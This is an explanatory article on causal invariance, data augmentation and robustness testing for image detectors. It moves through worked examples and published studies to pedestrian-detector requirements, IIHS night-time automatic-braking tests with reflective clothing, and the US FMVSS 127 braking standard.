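rainfall = storm + showers

level = rainfall + storm

Rain still raises the river by the same amount as before. But if storms have a variance of 1, the best rule changes from 1.5 × rainfall when showers have a variance of 1 to 1.25 × rainfall when they have a variance of 3. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) describes this problem for regression in general. Peters and colleagues offer a weaker test that is much harder to compute but still avoids false causes, provided that the environments do not affect the hidden variables.

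Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) note in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that no amount of data from the training environments can show whether a set of features will stay stable elsewhere. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) make the same point about the underlying mechanisms in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*. Justifying the assumption of stability in a new place therefore requires knowledge beyond the data from those environments.

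### A sign and its pole

Suppose every traffic sign in a training set stands on a pole, and a pole is equally good evidence of a sign at every site. The pole is then a stable and predictive feature, but it is not a causal one, because a sign moved from its pole to a wall is still a sign and the bare pole is not.

The second premise fails because signs and poles appeared together at every site. The third fails because an engineer's decision to put a sign at that spot leads to both the plate and the pole. Adding a hundred more sites where signs stand on poles would not fix either problem.

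The method by Peters and colleagues would handle this case safely. If the plate alone and the pole alone each give a stable prediction, the method reports no causes, because the two sets share no features. Invariant risk minimisation has no such safeguard. The pole meets its invariance criterion, and training favours keeping the pole because it adds information whenever the plate is small or blurred.

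A sign detector can sensibly rely on the pole as long as signs stand on poles, but it will do worse with signs on walls, overhead gantries and road crews' low stands.

### Does an object's appearance cause its label?

The river's level has causes among the recorded variables. It is less obvious what causes the label of a photograph.

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) uses a causal graph in which class causes appearance, since an animal has the shape of a cow because it is a cow. The setting separately causes features such as the colour of the landscape. A hidden common cause, which in the paper's example is the country, links the setting to the class, so a photograph taken in Switzerland is more likely to show a cow and a green pasture than a camel or a desert. Nothing in the image causes the class in this graph, so a detector restricted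 to causes would have to ignore the cow's shape as well as the grass.

A genuine object cue can also fail a stability test when the mix of animals changes. Suppose a blurry outline appears in 80% of deer photographs and 20% of dog photographs. Where deer and dogs are equally common, an animal with this outline is a deer 80% of the time. Where deer are nine times as common as dogs, the figure is 97%. The best prediction from the outline changes even though each animal's rate of showing it is the same in both places.

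Vuong and colleagues draw the arrow the other way. In their graph, a hidden factor in the scene helps produce the image and determines the label in the same way everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues give a reason to treat the image as a cause of the label, since a person wrote the label after looking at the image. Ilse and colleagues accept that a network which learned the annotator's rule would work well in new places, but add that the rule may itself use patterns that do not cause the class.

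These graphs describe different parts of one chain. The animal's class shapes its appearance, the camera records that appearance, and the annotator labels the image. The label matches the class when the photograph is clear, but when a sign is only ten pixels wide, the annotator may decide that it is a sign partly because it stands on a pole. The pole is then a cause of the label in the dataset, though it still isn't what makes the object a sign. This probably happens often with small objects, which people recognise far better when they can see the whole scene.

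Jalaldoust and Bareinboim allow a hidden variable to affect both image and label. For instance, it could be which of two teams labelled a picture, if each team handles pictures from its own cameras and only one counts scooters as motorcycles. The researchers assume only that the label depends on the image and the hidden variable in the same way everywhere. This narrows down the best prediction for a new place but doesn't fully determine it, so their method trains against the worst case that remains possible. On Coloured MNIST with the colours reversed, it scored 76%, while ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation and four other methods scored around 10%.

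### When an edited image counts as an intervention

An experimenter could break the link between cows and pasture by moving cows to a desert. Ilse and colleagues ask when editing the photograph has the same effect. Let h_d be the features that the setting produces, h_y those that the class produces, and f the process that turns both into an image. The condition is

aug( f(h_d, h_y) ) = f( do(h_d), h_y ),

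where do(h_d) means that someone sets the setting's features, in this case at random. The left side takes the photograph and then edits it. The right side changes the scene and then takes the photograph. Augmentation simulates an intervention if both routes lead to the same picture.

Rotating a handwritten digit comes close to meeting the condition, because turning the picture is the same as turning the paper, although a half-turn changes a 6 into a 9. For less obvious cases, Ilse and colleagues propose a way to choose augmentations. They train a network to tell which environment an image came from, repeat this with each kind of augmentation, and keep the kinds that make the network least accurate. The table gives percentage accuracy in environments left out of training.

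| Dataset | Ordinary training | Selected augmentations | All augmentations together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7 | 95.9 | 70.5 |
| Coloured MNIST | 17.1 | 74.1 | 65.4 |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 67.1 | 74.9 | 58.8 |

For Coloured MNIST, the procedure chose hue changes and small shifts, and accuracy came within one percentage point of the 75% possible from shape alone. On PACS, random rotation on its own sharply reduced accuracy. Rotating a picture of a horse doesn't change its label, but horses are usually upright, and the network could no longer use that to recognise them. An augmentation can therefore do harm even when it keeps the label correct.

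These tests may not expose a weakness in the selection procedure. If deer are common at one site and rare at another, the animals help to identify the site, so an augmentation that ruined their shapes would also score well. A person also has to put the right augmentation on the list. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody can check whether an augmentation alters all the features of the setting and none of the class's. In their simulation, with five features of each type, augmentation helped if it altered at least three of the setting's features, even when it also damaged some of the class's.

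### Separating content from style

A theorem by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, states when augmentation removes everything it should and nothing else. Each image x comes from content c and style s through a process f, so x = f(c, s). Augmentation produces a second image x̃ = f(c, s̃) with the same content and a different style. Content may influence style, but not the reverse. A network g then learns, without labels, by minimising

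E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term is small when both versions of an image get the same features. The second, the entropy H, rewards the network for spreading the features of different images evenly over the available range, which prevents it from giving every image the same output. According to the theorem, the best solution keeps all the information about content and none about style. A feature that depended on style would differ between the two versions of some images and raise the first term, while features that lost some of the content could not spread out as evenly.

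The proof relies on several assumptions:

- No two combinations of content and style produce the same image.
- Every combination of content and style can occur.
- Every style factor changes in some of the pairs, and can vary freely within at least a small range.
- Augmentation leaves the content exactly as it was, and f could have produced the altered image.
- All the factors vary continuously, the designer knows how many belong to the content, and training finds the best solution with unlimited data.

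Photographs violate the first assumption, since a white sheet in shadow can look the same as a black sheet in sunlight. The sign and its pole violate the second. A more basic limit is that "content" here means whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged. If no augmentation removes the pole, it counts as content, and the theorem guarantees that the network will keep it.

To test ordinary augmentation, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered scenes with seven kinds of object under a coloured spotlight. They made the pairs either by editing the finished image or by changing the scene before rendering it. The table shows how accurately a simple classifier identified the object from the network's features, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.14.

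| What differs between the two images | Finished image edited | Scene changed before rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Position (by cropping or moving) | 0.14 to 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Colour and position | 0.97 to 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the network was trained on pairs of small crops, its features predicted the background's hue perfectly but the object's class no better than chance. Two small crops of a picture may show different parts of the object or miss it altogether, but both usually include some background. The network learned the background because it was the most stable thing in the pairs. Training on labelled boxes prevents a detector from losing information about the object in this way, but its augmentations can preserve background cues for the same reason.

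### Where colour jitter and background swaps fall short

Hue jitter fails the commuting condition when it is meant to imitate a change of light, because no single lamp could produce the resulting colours, as the cross-colour ratio showed. It also changes the class's own features whenever colour helps to define the class.

The colours in the rendered scenes varied only in hue, but colour distortion changed them in three dimensions, producing images that the renderer could not have made. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that networks may then encode regularities that the distortion introduces, rather than the class.

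A background swap would meet the condition if the result matched a photograph of the same cow on a beach. Moving a real cow there would also change the light on its flank, its shadow and whatever hides its hooves, but a pasted cow keeps the light of the pasture. If the cut-out includes a rim of grass, the detector can still use some of the setting's features. If the cut-out loses a horn, the class's features have changed too. Both errors reduced accuracy in the experiments on background swapping. Swapping still helped a great deal there, so an augmentation can be useful without being a faithful intervention, but the guarantee then no longer applies.

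### Do causal features predict better?

If causes are the most stable features, a model that uses only causes should do best in new environments. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks that used tables of data about people to predict outcomes such as income, unemployment or a diabetes diagnosis. They used published research to sort each table's columns into groups. In the diabetes task, they classed education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They classed obesity as "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain.

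In all 16 tasks, models that used every column were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the original environments and new ones. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy in new environments than models limited to causes. The models limited to causes often had little information, and in seven tasks they usually predicted the most common answer. Adding columns that were effects of the target to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks that had such columns. The method by Peters and colleagues returned any causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it.

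The river example shows how this can happen without contradicting the theory. Predicting the level from rainfall alone gives an error variance of 1, and adding the gauge reading cuts it to 0.5. If the gauge becomes less accurate, the combined rule gets worse, but the gauge's error variance has to more than triple before rainfall alone does better, so a non-causal feature can stay useful through a moderate change.

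Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the supposed causes were often the unstable features. In the three tasks with the largest gaps, many columns classed as causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had links to the target that changed greatly between environments, while the links for many non-causal columns barely changed. They conclude that either the columns were classed wrongly or hidden variables interfered, so the conditions for causal stability did not hold.

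Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case where the causal model wins. They generated a target from the formula

y = a x + s (b · r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r a list of non-causal ones, and s equals 1 in training. With s still at 1 in the test, the model that used all the features did better. With s at −1, the model that used only x did better. But the formula produces y from r, so r is by the usual definition a cause of y whose effect reverses. The simulation shows that stable features beat unstable ones, which nobody disputes.

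The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict the theory, but that its assumptions seem unrealistic for such data. The reply explains the results by comparing the features' links in the old and new environments, which an engineer cannot do before collecting data from the new one. The practical finding therefore stands for someone choosing features in advance: expert opinion about causes was a poor guide to which features would stay stable.

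### From tables to images

This evidence applies only partly to images. An expert can sort the named columns of a table into causes and non-causes, but nobody can sort pixels this way, and a network may mix object and background in a single feature. The causes in the tables were also weak evidence. Past smoking, for example, is a poor guide to whether a particular person has diabetes, whereas a clear view of an animal is nearly enough to tell whether it is a cow. Ignoring the background of a clear photograph therefore loses far less useful information than ignoring most of a medical record. The link between background and object can also disappear completely, as in the Waterbirds test images, while many non-causal columns in the tables kept nearly the same link to the target.

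Nastl and Hardt leave other kinds of data to future work, but mention promising results for causal methods on camera-trap photographs and on a version of PACS where the task is to tell urban from non-urban examples. Their finding that effects of the target improve predictions fits images well. If class causes appearance, a cow's shape is such an effect, and a detector should use it. For a detector, the useful distinction is between features that belong to the object and features that merely accompany it.

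### A few labelled images from the new place

Engineers can often label a few images from the place where a detector will work. Kostin and colleagues use linear regression to examine how much causal knowledge adds in that case. Their example is diagnosing skin cancer in two groups of patients with different skin tones. The causes of the disease predict it in the same way in both groups. One symptom looks different depending on skin tone, and a second symptom may or may not. If the second symptom is unaffected by skin tone, a model that uses it along with the causes is as stable as one that uses only the causes, and more accurate.

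Causal knowledge thus supplies a short list of candidate models, and the new labels help to choose among them. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train one model for each candidate set of features on the plentiful old data.
2. With half of the new data, train a fresh model and discard any candidate whose predictions differ too much from it.
3. With the other half, combine the remaining candidates, discard any that are far from the combination, and repeat.

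The number of new labels needed depends on the margin Δ, the difference in error between the best candidate and the others in the new place. For k candidates, it is roughly

n ≈ log(k) / Δ.

Ignoring constant factors, choosing between two candidates requires about 7 labels at a margin of 0.1 and about 69 at a margin of 0.01. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new data may require about log(k) / Δ² labels, which is 69 and 6,900 for the same margins. Kostin and colleagues also prove that no procedure can reliably do better than the first formula, even with unlimited old data.

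Larger shifts tend to produce larger margins, so causal knowledge helps most when the new place is very different. When the margin is too small to detect, choosing the wrong candidate does little harm. The proofs cover linear models with known features, not neural networks, but a similar approach seems reasonable for detectors. An engineer could train one version with ordinary backgrounds and one with swapped backgrounds, then compare them on a few dozen labelled images from the new site, though the choice would be valid only for that site.

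### Interventions that separate the two

If a sign's plate and pole always appear together, observations from more places cannot show which one a detector uses. An experimenter has to vary them independently.

| Plate | Pole | Correct answer | Detector that uses the plate | Detector that uses the pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Sign | Sign | Sign |
| Present | Absent | Sign | Sign | No sign |
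| Absent | Present | No sign | No sign | Sign |
| Absent | Absent | No sign | No sign | No sign |

The detectors disagree only in the two middle rows. Roads with bare poles provide examples for the third row, but for the second, someone has to take a sign off its pole or find one on a wall. Most real detectors will fall between these extremes, so the change in confidence is more informative than the final answer. If the score drops from 0.9 to 0.6 when the pole is removed and the plate is unchanged, the detector relies partly on the pole.

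The cleanest test of whether a detector relies on the pole is to photograph the same plate on its pole and against a wall, with the same camera, distance and light. Images with the pole edited out are easier to make, but the editing can itself disturb the detector. Erasing a pole-sized piece of scenery instead shows how much of the drop in detection comes from the editing. Large and small plates need separate results, because some reliance on the pole is reasonable when the plate is barely visible.

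Tests should also alter the object itself. Replacing the sign's plate with a blank board of the same size, while leaving the pole and street unchanged, shows whether the detector responds to the sign's design or to any flat panel on a post. Changing the plate's colour and outline separately shows which of these features affect detection.

These experiments can identify what causes the detector's output but not what makes something a sign, because that depends on how people define the class. Detecting a blank board on a pole is a false alarm for a driving system, but it may be correct for a road authority looking for signs whose paint has worn away.

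## How can invariance be written as a requirement and tested?

Photographing a sign with and without its pole can show which cues a detector relies on. An engineer who has to approve the detector must also decide in advance what result is good enough. "The detector shall be robust to lighting" does not settle this, because every detector tolerates some changes of light and fails under a large enough one. A testable requirement has five parts:

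- the factor that varies and how to measure it, such as the light falling on the road in lux (full moonlight gives about 0.2 lux, an office desk about 500)
- the range over which the factor varies
- the part of the output that must stay the same
- the permitted error
- the conditions under which the system may decline to answer

The last part is necessary because no camera works in thick fog or with mud on the lens. It also needs a limit, or a system could pass by switching itself off whenever the scene became difficult.

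### An example for a pedestrian detector

All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Object | A person standing or walking, with at least 80% of the body in view |
| Light level | 0.2 to 50,000 lux at the road surface, with the car's low beams on below 1,000 lux |
| Clothing texture | Plain dark, plain light, striped, patterned, a reflective jacket, dark clothes with reflective strips |
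| Height in the image | 40 to 400 pixels |
| Background | Empty road, parked cars, shop fronts, trees, other people |
| Output that must stay the same | The class "pedestrian", with a confidence score above the braking system's threshold |
| Output that must follow the person | The box, whose overlap with the true box must be at least half of the total area the two cover |
| Permitted error | At most 5% of people missed in every combination of the four factors, and at most one false alarm per 1,000 images without people |
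| Declining to answer | Allowed if the light is outside the range or something blocks the lens, with a warning within half a second. Inside the range, declining counts as a miss. |

The limits should follow from how the detector will be used. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 26 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child 1.1 m tall is 43 pixels tall at that distance, so a minimum height of 40 pixels makes sense.

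This requirement is looser than the equation f(T(x)) = f(x), because the confidence score may vary as long as it stays above the threshold. For example, if the threshold for braking is 0.5, the car still brakes when the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

### Testing without new labels

Metamorphic testing checks a program by comparing its outputs on two related inputs. For a detector, it works like this:

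1. Run the detector on a street photograph that nobody has labelled. Suppose it finds three people.
2. Make an altered copy and work out how the output should change. Darkening the photograph should leave all three boxes where they are, while mirroring it should swap their left and right positions.
3. Run the detector on the copy and flag any box that has vanished, appeared or moved to the wrong place.

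If the detector finds only two people in the darkened copy but more in the original image, the tester knows without a label that at least one answer is wrong. The expected answer comes from the covariance equation, f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)). The traffic-light tests by Lu and colleagues apply the same idea to colours and arrows.

A metamorphic test doesn't show which answer is wrong. If the third "person" was really a lamp post, dropping it was correct. A detector also passes if it misses the same person in both images, so the tester still needs some labelled images to measure misses directly. The method also doesn't specify how much to darken the photograph.

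### How much change should a detector tolerate?

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose human vision as the standard: if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the machine's. They first needed a measure of change that works for any alteration. The setting of a brightness control is a poor measure, because brightening a dark image makes objects easier to see and brightening a pale one makes them harder to see. They therefore define visual change as

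Δ = 1 − VIF(x, x′),

where VIF, short for visual information fidelity, is an existing score that estimates how well the altered image x′ preserves the visible information in the original x. A perfect copy scores 1. They set Δ to 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image.

About 2,000 people then looked at images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. Hu and colleagues used eight alterations, including frost, blur, noise and brightness, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each. They sorted the pairs by Δ and looked for the point where performance dropped by more than chance would explain. For frost, accuracy held until Δ reached 0.84, and answers stayed consistent with those for the originals until it reached 0.91. For random colour changes, both limits were 0.48.

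These limits go into two requirements:

- **Correctness-preservation:** accuracy on altered images within the human range must be at least as high as on the originals.
- **Prediction-preservation:** the share of answers that stay the same across the human range must be at least as high as under the slightest changes. This needs no labels, so it amounts to a metamorphic test with a range and a pass mark.

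None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. They attribute this to the networks not having been trained on the full range of changes, but the statistical test also made passing extremely difficult. To pass, a network's drop in accuracy plus 1.645 times the drop's standard deviation had to be zero or less. With added noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points, from 99.53% to 99.08%, and the standard deviation was 0.61 points. It would have needed an impossible 100.5% accuracy on noisy images to pass, a full point above its accuracy on clean ones.

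The standard deviation was so large because it measured the spread between batches of 50 images, which does not shrink as the number of batches grows. Using the uncertainty of the average over all 200 batches would cut the margin from 1 point to about 0.07. ResNet50 would still fail the noise test, but some networks that lost nothing on other alterations might pass those tests.

A test that compares a network only with itself can also give a low rank to a network that rarely changes its answers, or pass one that is usually wrong. Under noise, the network that kept the most answers (99.7%) ranked fifth of six on prediction-preservation because it was compared with the 99.8% it had kept under the slightest changes. In a small worked example by Hu and colleagues, a network that is right a third of the time both before and after brightening satisfies correctness-preservation. A requirement for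 a pedestrian detector should therefore also set an absolute limit on misses.

The human limits apply only to similar images and tasks. For frost, the accuracy limit was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs but 0.61 on tiny CIFAR-10 images, so a road camera would need its own experiment. Hu and colleagues intend the method for detectors too but tested only classifiers. Human vision may also be too low a standard at night, when drivers often fail to see pedestrians in time.

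### Misses and worst conditions

Average precision can hide a large rise in misses, as it did when Zlotnikov and colleagues changed the backgrounds. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may not brake, so a test report should give the miss rate separately.

Averaging over conditions can also mislead. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads (findings repeated in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, IIHS, 2025). Nearly three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness, so the average looks good even though the systems do little in the conditions where most of the deaths occur.

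### The reflective-clothing test

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) reports an IIHS test of three 2023 cars: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car drove at 40 km/h (25 mph) towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road from the near or far side. The dummy wore black or white clothes, a reflective jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crossing had either no street lighting, 10 lux of street lighting, or the 20 lux that the federal government recommends.

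The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of its 59 and the Subaru in one of its 53. The table shows how much the Honda and Mazda, with low beams on, slowed on average before impact. A figure below 100% means that at least one run ended in a collision.

| Car and street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
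| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

The Subaru stopped in time in every condition except strips at 10 lux, where it slowed by 82% on average. High beams raised the speed reduction to 40% for the Honda and 68% for the Mazda, but the researchers tested high beams only with black clothes and no street lighting.

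Reflective strips help human drivers recognise a walking person's movement, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed when the test pedestrian wore them. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate bright segments instead of a whole body, though they say the cause is unclear. All three cars use cameras and two also have radar, so the fault could also lie in how a system combines its sensor data or decides to brake. The study did not test strips on bright orange or yellow material, which is how road workers usually wear them.

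The American motoring organisation AAA later tested the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that the clothing's effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, so the problem extends beyond the IIHS outfits.

IIHS ran each condition at most three times per direction. Three successful stops are weak evidence, because a car that hit the dummy in 60% of runs would still stop three times in a row 6% of the time. The Subaru's record is convincing because it holds across many conditions.

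### Varying the factors together

The results also show why changing one factor at a time is not enough. Starting from black clothes and no street lighting, white clothes alone did not change the Honda's speed reduction, and 10 lux alone raised it to only 9%. Together they raised it to 95%. For the Mazda, the jacket and 20 lux each helped alone, but adding the jacket at 20 lux lowered the speed reduction from 84% to 62%. More light did not always help either, as the Honda slowed less for white clothes at 20 lux than at 10 lux.

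Testing every combination of conditions takes many images. If the tester of the illustrative detector picks five light levels, six kinds of clothing, four bands of height and five backgrounds, there are 600 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate in one combination is below 5% takes 59 independent images without a miss, because a detector that missed 5% of people would get through all 59 only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). All 600 combinations would therefore take 35,400 images. Using 59 frames from one video would not meet the requirement, because they are not independent.

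Even a detector that missed 0.1% of people would, by chance, miss someone in about 34 of the 600 combinations. The plan therefore needs a rule, fixed in advance, for retesting these combinations with more images.

A smaller test plan covers every pair of settings, such as each kind of clothing at each light level, and needs at least 30 combinations. But it can miss a failure that depends on three factors, such as a small figure in dark clothes in front of a dark hedge. The tester can use edited images to help search the full set of combinations for likely failures, then test those with real photographs.

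### The US rule on automatic braking

In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for other vehicles and pedestrians. The standard applies to the whole vehicle, so it sets no accuracy requirement for the detector itself. In the pedestrian tests, the car must warn the driver and brake in time to avoid touching a standard test dummy. The table shows these tests from eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the official online text.

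| Pedestrian | Car's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right, in line with the car's centre | 10–60 | Daylight and dark |
| Adult crossing from the right, in line with the car's right side | 10–60 | Daylight |
| Adult crossing from the left at a run | 10–60 | Daylight |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 | Daylight |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 | Daylight and dark |
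| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 | Daylight and dark |

"Dark" means no more than 0.2 lux, apart from the car's own lights, and the car must pass with low beams and again with high beams. "Daylight" means at least 2,000 lux. The system must also turn on a warning light if it detects a fault or a blocked sensor, or can no longer meet the requirements. The standard gives no figure for how often the light may come on.

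The standard takes effect for most manufacturers on 1 September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite its title, the proposal is still open to public comment. NHTSA reports that in early tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. A safety group quoted by Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The car industry has also challenged the standard in court, and the case has been on hold since February 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

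ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles more broadly. It provides a framework for setting and checking safety requirements, but developers must choose figures such as those in the pedestrian example themselves.

### What a pass leaves open

A car that passes the federal tests may still fail in conditions they leave out. The tests include no rain, fog or driving towards a low sun. They also do not cover light levels between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, a range that includes most lit streets at night. The IIHS street lighting of 10 and 20 lux falls in this range, and the Honda and Mazda results show that performance there does not always improve with more light.

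Adding a missing factor to a test can change the results considerably. When IIHS introduced a night-time test in 2022, more than half of the first 23 vehicles earned only a basic score or no credit (*Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, IIHS, 2022).

Another weakness of tests with edited images is that the edits may not resemble real conditions. Darkening a daytime photograph leaves the sun's shadows in place and doesn't add headlights or the image noise that cameras produce at night. Reflective strips send light back towards the headlights, so a real strip would look much brighter than one painted grey in the image. A detector can therefore pass the edited test and fail on the road, or fail the test only because of the editing. To check the edits, a tester can photograph some scenes in both good and poor light, darken the well-lit versions, and see whether the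 detector misses the same people in the edited and real dark images.

Manufacturers may also tune their systems to a known test. In the regular IIHS night-time test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, the CR-V had earned the second-highest rating, "advanced". Kidd and Spivey warn that strict specifications for dummies may encourage systems that work well only on those dummies, and they recommend varying the clothing. The federal standard reduces this problem for speed by letting testers choose any value within the range. Testers could also draw clothing and backgrounds from a large collection that manufacturers have not seen.

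Tuning can be useful, since a good test gives manufacturers a reason to improve. AAA found that night-time pedestrian avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. But a system can avoid more pedestrians by braking more readily at everything. The federal standard tests for false braking only in daylight and in only two situations, a steel plate on the road and a gap between two parked cars. Truck drivers have reported false braking caused by the shadows of overpasses, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. A requirement for insensitivity to lighting should therefore test for false braking at shadows on an empty road as well as braking for people in the dark.
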